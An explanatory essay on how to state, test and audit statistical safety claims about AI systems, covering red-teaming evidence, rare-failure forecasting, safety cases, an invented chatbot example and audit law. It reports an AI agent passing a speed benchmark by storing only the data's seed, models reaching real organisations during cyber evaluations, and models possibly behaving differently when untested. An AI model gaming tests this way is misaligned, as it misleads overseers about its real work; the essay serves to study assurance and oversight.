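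Kaur concludes that larger benchmarks won't help with very rare harms. When p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a run of at most 100,000 prompts without a failure can't even halve the odds that the harm's rate is p rather than p/2. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer with a cheap automatic grader could exceed it, though finding that many independent prompts would be harder than grading them.

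Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team can also break 85% of acceptable models, those odds fall by a factor of only 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the team first attacks a model known to have the dangerous ability. Hardly any laboratory publishes the result of such a control, Kaur reports. A hundred linked attempts by the same expert count as one trial, because each depends on the earlier ones.

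To examine the second condition, Kaur compared the requests in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test requests resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real ones, so the suites don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

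Current reporting makes many results impossible to interpret. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, the newest from 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and tests. That result came from Anthropic, which reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which users would want to know.

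### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

A test without failures can contain more information than the rule of three uses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so a developer can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is even if the model never writes it during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to estimate how risk grows with the number of requests.

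Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The more requests there are, the more likely it is that one has an unusually high elicitation probability. Suppose the highest is 1 in 100,000 among 100 requests, 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, and 1 in 1,000 among 10,000. In a test of those 10,000 requests, the model would probably never misbehave. But if the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the behaviour. To make this kind of forecast, the researchers fit an extreme-value distribution, a curve that describes the largest values in a sample, to the highest probabilities they observe.

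The forecast fails if the pattern doesn't continue. The highest values in a small test may not yet follow the curve that describes the extremes. A group of requests missing from the test, such as those in another language, may also have much higher probabilities than the curve predicts. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small trial, but future users may behave differently, and attackers will search for the worst request rather than send a typical one. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, and the lack of them is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use a forecast as a safety limit.

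A developer can reduce these problems by continuing to measure after release. If the highest elicitation probability rises faster than forecast, the developer has a warning, possibly before the first harmful answer. The method is therefore more convincing as monitoring than as a guarantee before release.

### After an update

An update, even one that only fixes a known fault, breaks the assumption that the system in use is the one that passed the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can raise the failure rate without limit, and that confidence in a repair seems to require a long run without failures afterwards. A strict tester therefore restarts the count of tests without failure at zero. If the model changes every month, the count may never reach 3,000.

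Starting again discards useful evidence if most updates do no harm. Bayesian statistics allows a tester to keep some of it. Suppose she began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the old version then passed 3,000 independent tests. She now gives a 5% chance that its failure rate is above 0.1%. She is 90% sure that an update has left the rate unchanged, and fears that otherwise it has risen to 1%. The chance that the new version's rate is above 0.1% is then

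0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

Next, the new version passes 250 new tests. The chance of this would be only 8% if the rate had risen to 1%, compared with about 92% if it hadn't changed. The probability that the update did harm therefore falls from 10% to about 1%, and the chance that the rate is above 0.1% falls back to just under 5%. She needed 250 new tests instead of 3,000. If any of the 250 had failed, the probability that the update did harm would have risen to about 57%.

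How many tests she saves depends on how large a rise in the failure rate she is worried about. A rise to 0.2% is harder to detect than a rise to 1%, and ruling it out to the same standard takes about 800 tests without a failure.

The source of the 90% also matters. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight harmless updates in a row therefore justify 9/10, but only if they were tested thoroughly enough to know that they were harmless and the ninth is the same kind of change. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed. The problem is probably worse for neural networks, because further training can change every weight. Eight small changes to a filter are very weak evidence about the effect of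 replacing the model behind it.

The 250 tests should use new prompts. Developers may have trained the update on the old ones, especially any that had caused trouble, so passing them again is weak evidence about other requests. The old prompts are still worth re-running to compare the answers. If many have changed, the tester should lower her 90% before she counts any of the old evidence.

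## Writing and reviewing an assurance claim

If a tester's report leaves out which copy of the system she tested or where the prompts came from, nobody can check the result or notice when an update has made it out of date, even if she counted her trials correctly.

### Safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a document called a safety case for this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has five parts:

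- The claim is what has to be true, for example that a chatbot almost never gives dangerous advice.
- The context is where the claim is supposed to hold: this version, these customers, these tools.
- The evidence consists of test results, proofs and records from actual use.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The assumptions are whatever the argument needs but the evidence doesn't show, such as that next year's customers will ask the same kinds of questions as this year's.

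"The model passed 3,000 tests" supports "the chatbot is safe for our customers" only with an argument that the tests resemble what customers do. Developers can easily leave out this argument, because a high score looks convincing without it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Each kind fails in a different way when the system changes. A model that can't plan a cyberattack alone may be able to once a customer connects it to hacking tools. Outside controls are part of the deployed system, so testing the model alone provides no evidence about them. An argument from trust holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

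### An overstated claim, rewritten

This example is invented. A company writes about its chatbot, Heron:

> The model refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time.

The figure comes from a test in which three of 3,000 answers were harmful. The first thing to add is the checkpoint and number format:

> Checkpoint Heron-0814, in its 8-bit version, refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time.

The company tested the 8-bit file that customers use. Next come the serving settings and the scaffold:

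> Checkpoint Heron-0814 refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time in its 8-bit version at temperature 0.7, with version 12 of our instructions, the input filter on and no tools.

The claim no longer covers business customers who turn the filter off, or a planned version of Heron that can search the web.

The writer should also state where the "dangerous requests" came from. Staff went through the requests that English-speaking customers sent in June, marked the dangerous ones, and drew 600 of them at random, each from a different customer. If they had used a public list of harmful prompts instead, the test would have provided no statistical basis for a claim about customers.

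The number of independent trials changes the claim most. Heron answered each of the 600 requests five times, and the three harmful answers came from two requests. The company therefore counts each request as one trial, which fails if any of its five answers is harmful. With two failures instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

6.3/600 ≈ 1.05%.

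Last come the scoring rule and the date. A language model did the scoring and counted an answer as harmful if it contained steps that a reader could follow. In an earlier check, this grader had caught 90 of 100 answers that experts considered harmful. If it catches the same share of Heron's failures, the limit rises to 1.05%/0.9, or about 1.2%. The full claim is now:

> On 1–3 September 2026, we tested the 8-bit version of checkpoint Heron-0814 at temperature 0.7, with version 12 of our instructions, the input filter on and no tools. We drew 600 dangerous requests at random from those that English-speaking customers sent in June, and sampled five answers to each. A language model that catches about 90% of answers containing harmful steps flagged three of the 3,000 answers, which were responses to two of the requests. With 95% confidence, at most 1.2% of answers to requests like these are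 harmful.

The limit is 12 times the failure rate in the original sentence. Heron's true rate may well be near 0.1%, but the test can't show that. To support the 99.9% figure, the company would need to test about 6,300 different requests with no more than two failures, even if the grader were perfect.

Another party can now test the claim and decide in advance what result would contradict it. If the failure rate were exactly at the limit, a new sample of 600 requests from the same source, scored by the same grader, would contain 12 or more failing requests less than 3% of the time. A result that bad would be strong evidence that the claim is wrong or that something has changed.

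### The requirement gap and the model gap

Heron could meet this claim and still be a bad product. A chatbot that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but it also refuses a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. The test also used single requests, whereas a customer may lead up to a dangerous question over an hour of conversation.

Developers write down requirements and build a test environment based on a model of the real world, then revise a program until it passes. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name two gaps in this process. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. The model gap is the difference between the modelled world and the real one.

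Their main example is a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had to make one faster, and its version achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark generated its data predictably from a seed, so the agent's program stored only the seed and regenerated the data when asked. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users supply. The model gap was the predictable test data. Random data would have exposed the trick but left the requirement unwritten, and writing the requirement wouldn't have made the test data realistic.

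A mathematical proof can close what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, in which a program breaks a written requirement under modelled conditions and the tests miss it. It can't close the other two gaps, and they argue that nobody can generally certify those as closed. People often can't state a rule until they see it broken. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one. And however much detail someone adds to the model of the world, they still have to ask what it leaves out.

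Some narrow claims can be tested exhaustively. An 8-bit adder has to return (x + y) mod 256 for 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a test can cover them all, but the result applies only to the arithmetic. The adder's speed, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need its own requirement and model.

Krentsel and colleagues support the framework with cases they chose, so their paper doesn't show which gap causes more failures. Some cases involve both gaps. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, where the models reached real organisations, the modelled world wrongly excluded internet access, and the written task didn't require a model to stop if it found evidence that this was false. Only three of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were affected, so a smaller trial of the environment would probably have shown no problem.

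Separating the two gaps is still useful because different people have to fix them. Engineers can make a test more realistic, but only the people responsible for a product can decide what counts as acceptable. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help with either gap if they all work from the same documents.

Careful small-scale use can expose a model gap before it does much damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

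### The reviewer's questions

A reviewer can work through a claim in the following order, because an early failure often makes the later questions pointless. For example, if the test score came from leaked answers, there is no reason to check which weights the company serves.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the claim mean, and is it what people need? | Definitions, with borderline cases judged by the people affected | Graders disagree about what counts, or a useless system would score well |
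| 2. Can someone else get the number? | Code, prompts, settings and full logs | A re-run falls outside the tolerance, or the logs show leakage or shortcuts |
| 3. How much does it vary? | Results for every prompt and every run | A few prompts cause most failures, or the score depends on the seed |
| 4. Does the converted copy behave like the original? | An error budget, or the same test on the copy | The copy answers many prompts differently, even if the totals match |
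| 5. Does any proof cover the running program? | The program's number format and order of operations, and the smallest margin proved | Rounding errors could exceed the margin |
| 6. Do users get the tested system? | Identity tests, server logs or attested hardware | The service's answers differ from a reference copy's |
| 7. Does the test resemble actual use? | An operational profile, and a trial of the whole product | A common kind of request has no test cases |
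| 8. Are there enough trials? | The number of independent trials and the grader's miss rate | The upper limit is above the claimed failure rate |
| 9. When does the claim lapse? | A list of triggers, and a named person who can suspend use | The system has changed since the test and nobody has checked it |

Heron's original sentence fails question 8. The rewritten sentence passes it but still needs a better answer to question 1, such as a second test with urgent and harmless requests that Heron should answer.

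*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) focuses most on the first question. In its example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts which employees will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. The accuracy figure supports only the prediction, and only for the kind of people the employer used to hire. It doesn't show that the model measures diligence, because people also leave over bad working conditions or better offers. It also doesn't show that rejecting these applicants would improve recruitment. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle what a low score means, because both explanations fit it equally well.

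Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim that affects how they treat people. They set out four possible findings, each with its own consequence:

1. If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution rewrites or withdraws it.
2. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution gathers more, narrows the use or holds off.
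3. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may go ahead with that use only, and has to monitor it.
4. If the evidence contradicts the claim or an important assumption fails, the institution suspends the affected use and reconsiders past decisions.

This is better than a pass-or-fail verdict because most claims about AI systems probably belong in the middle two groups. Mukundan and colleagues also warn against averaging the answers into a single risk score, which would let strong evidence on one question hide a serious weakness on another. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their procedure leads to better decisions, and that a completed template provides no assurance on its own.

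### When to test again

Each detail in a claim is also something that can change. The sensible response depends on which one did:

- After a change of weights, the tester repeats the test with new prompts, though she may be able to carry over some of the old evidence.
- After a change of compiler, kernel, chip or number format, she compares the new outputs with the old ones on the same prompts, and repeats the full test if they differ by more than the tolerance. A proof about the old program lapses until someone checks that it covers the new one.
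- When the product gets new tools, instructions or filters, she runs the test through the whole product.
- When new kinds of users arrive, she compares their requests with the old operational profile and tests whatever is missing.
- If the grader changes, she rescores the old answers, so that a stricter grader doesn't look like a worse model.
- After an incident, she keeps the logs, works out which assumption failed and adds a test for it.

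Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring the assumptions directly. In their example, a program passes its tests on a GPU and then runs out of memory because a driver update has reduced the amount available. A monitor that checks available memory could give a warning before the program crashes. They also want each safety argument to have a version number, an owner and a list of conditions that would invalidate it.

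Companies' own triggers for review are usually broader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's externally deployed models and some internal uses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. Neither trigger for revision clearly covers a software change like the one that made some of Anthropic's servers discard the best token.

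### Who may check, and with what access

An outside party can answer only the questions for which it has the material.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The published claim | Check the arithmetic and look for missing conditions | Any check of the data |
| Ordinary use of the service | Replicate the finding with new prompts | Reproducing the original test, or proving which weights gave the answers |
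| Logs of the test | Rescore the answers, and look for shortcuts and related failures | Getting new answers from the tested model |
| Weights, settings and test code | Reproduce the test, compare number formats and try new attacks | Showing that customers get the same system |
| All of these, plus records from the live servers | Compare the tested system with the one in use | Deciding what people want, or ruling out future changes |

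OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set limits on how capable AI systems may become before developers must prove that their safeguards are adequate. It published its own models' scores. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), a Greek article that cites TechCrunch, these scores come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need at least shared code and test text.

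In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

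The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model. They recommend keeping uneditable records of what agents did and tracking whether models recognise tests. An investigator could use such records to reconstruct an incident if the developer hands them over. The records wouldn't support a claim about Heron's customers, who use a finished model with its own settings and filters. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for internal and external deployment as well.

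In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much these evaluators can check will depend on their access. If they can run the model weights and read the logs, they can reproduce a safety test and try their own prompts. With access only to meetings and reports, they could judge whether staff followed the company's procedures but would have to take the test results on trust. They would also need permission to publish findings that the company dislikes.

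The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

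The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. An auditor could find full compliance without re-running any tests. "Catastrophic" refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so most of Heron's dangerous requests would fall outside the audit.

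The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. The law doesn't specify whether these include weights or test logs. An auditor could argue that they do, because the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and she may need the logs to tell whether a statement is false. A developer could reply that its written records are enough.

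The developer may also make her work on its premises and forbid her to copy anything or take notes. She could still re-run a test there if the developer allowed it, but she couldn't give the materials to a second team to see whether it got the same result. The public and the state receive a redacted report. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

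More access would answer most, but not all, of the reviewer's questions. Mukundan and colleagues argue that source code and weights can help explain how a model produced an output without showing what that output means. An auditor with all of the hiring model's weights could work out exactly why an applicant got a low score and still not know whether the applicant was lazy.

### The cost of a full specification

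One objection to claims like Heron's is that they take too much work and don't last. A company that changes its instructions every week can't draw 600 new requests and have experts check a grader each time. The system may also have changed by the time an auditor has read the claim.

Much of the detail in an assurance claim takes little work to record, because the checkpoint, number format, temperature and version of the instructions are already in configuration files, and a program can copy them into the claim. Finding realistic requests and checking the scores takes more work. A dated claim with a list of triggers is also safer when it becomes obsolete, because readers can see that it has. People may still quote an undated claim, such as "The model refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time", three versions later.

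How much expensive testing and review a system gets can depend on how much harm a failure would do. Krentsel and colleagues would let routine changes pass with inexpensive automatic checks, and save realistic tests and human attention for changes that could do serious or irreversible harm. They suggest a series of tests that starts with an inexpensive simulation and ends with a small group of real users, so that most bad versions fail before the more expensive stages. Mukundan and colleagues also want stricter review where the consequences are severe or the evidence is hard to interpret. If Heron recommends recipes, a weekly automatic test and a page of settings may be enough. If it answers questions about drug doses, the company should repeat the full test before any change that could affect those answers.

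This is a good reply, but it relies on someone judging the consequences before the evidence is available, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to judge them minor. For severe risks, someone who doesn't benefit from the release should make that decision. Small changes can also add up: fifty updates that each raise the rate of harmful answers by 0.02 percentage points would raise it by one point in total, though routine tests would probably not detect any single update's effect. The company therefore also needs to run a full test at fixed intervals, and should compare the results with those of the version it originally tested instead of last week's.
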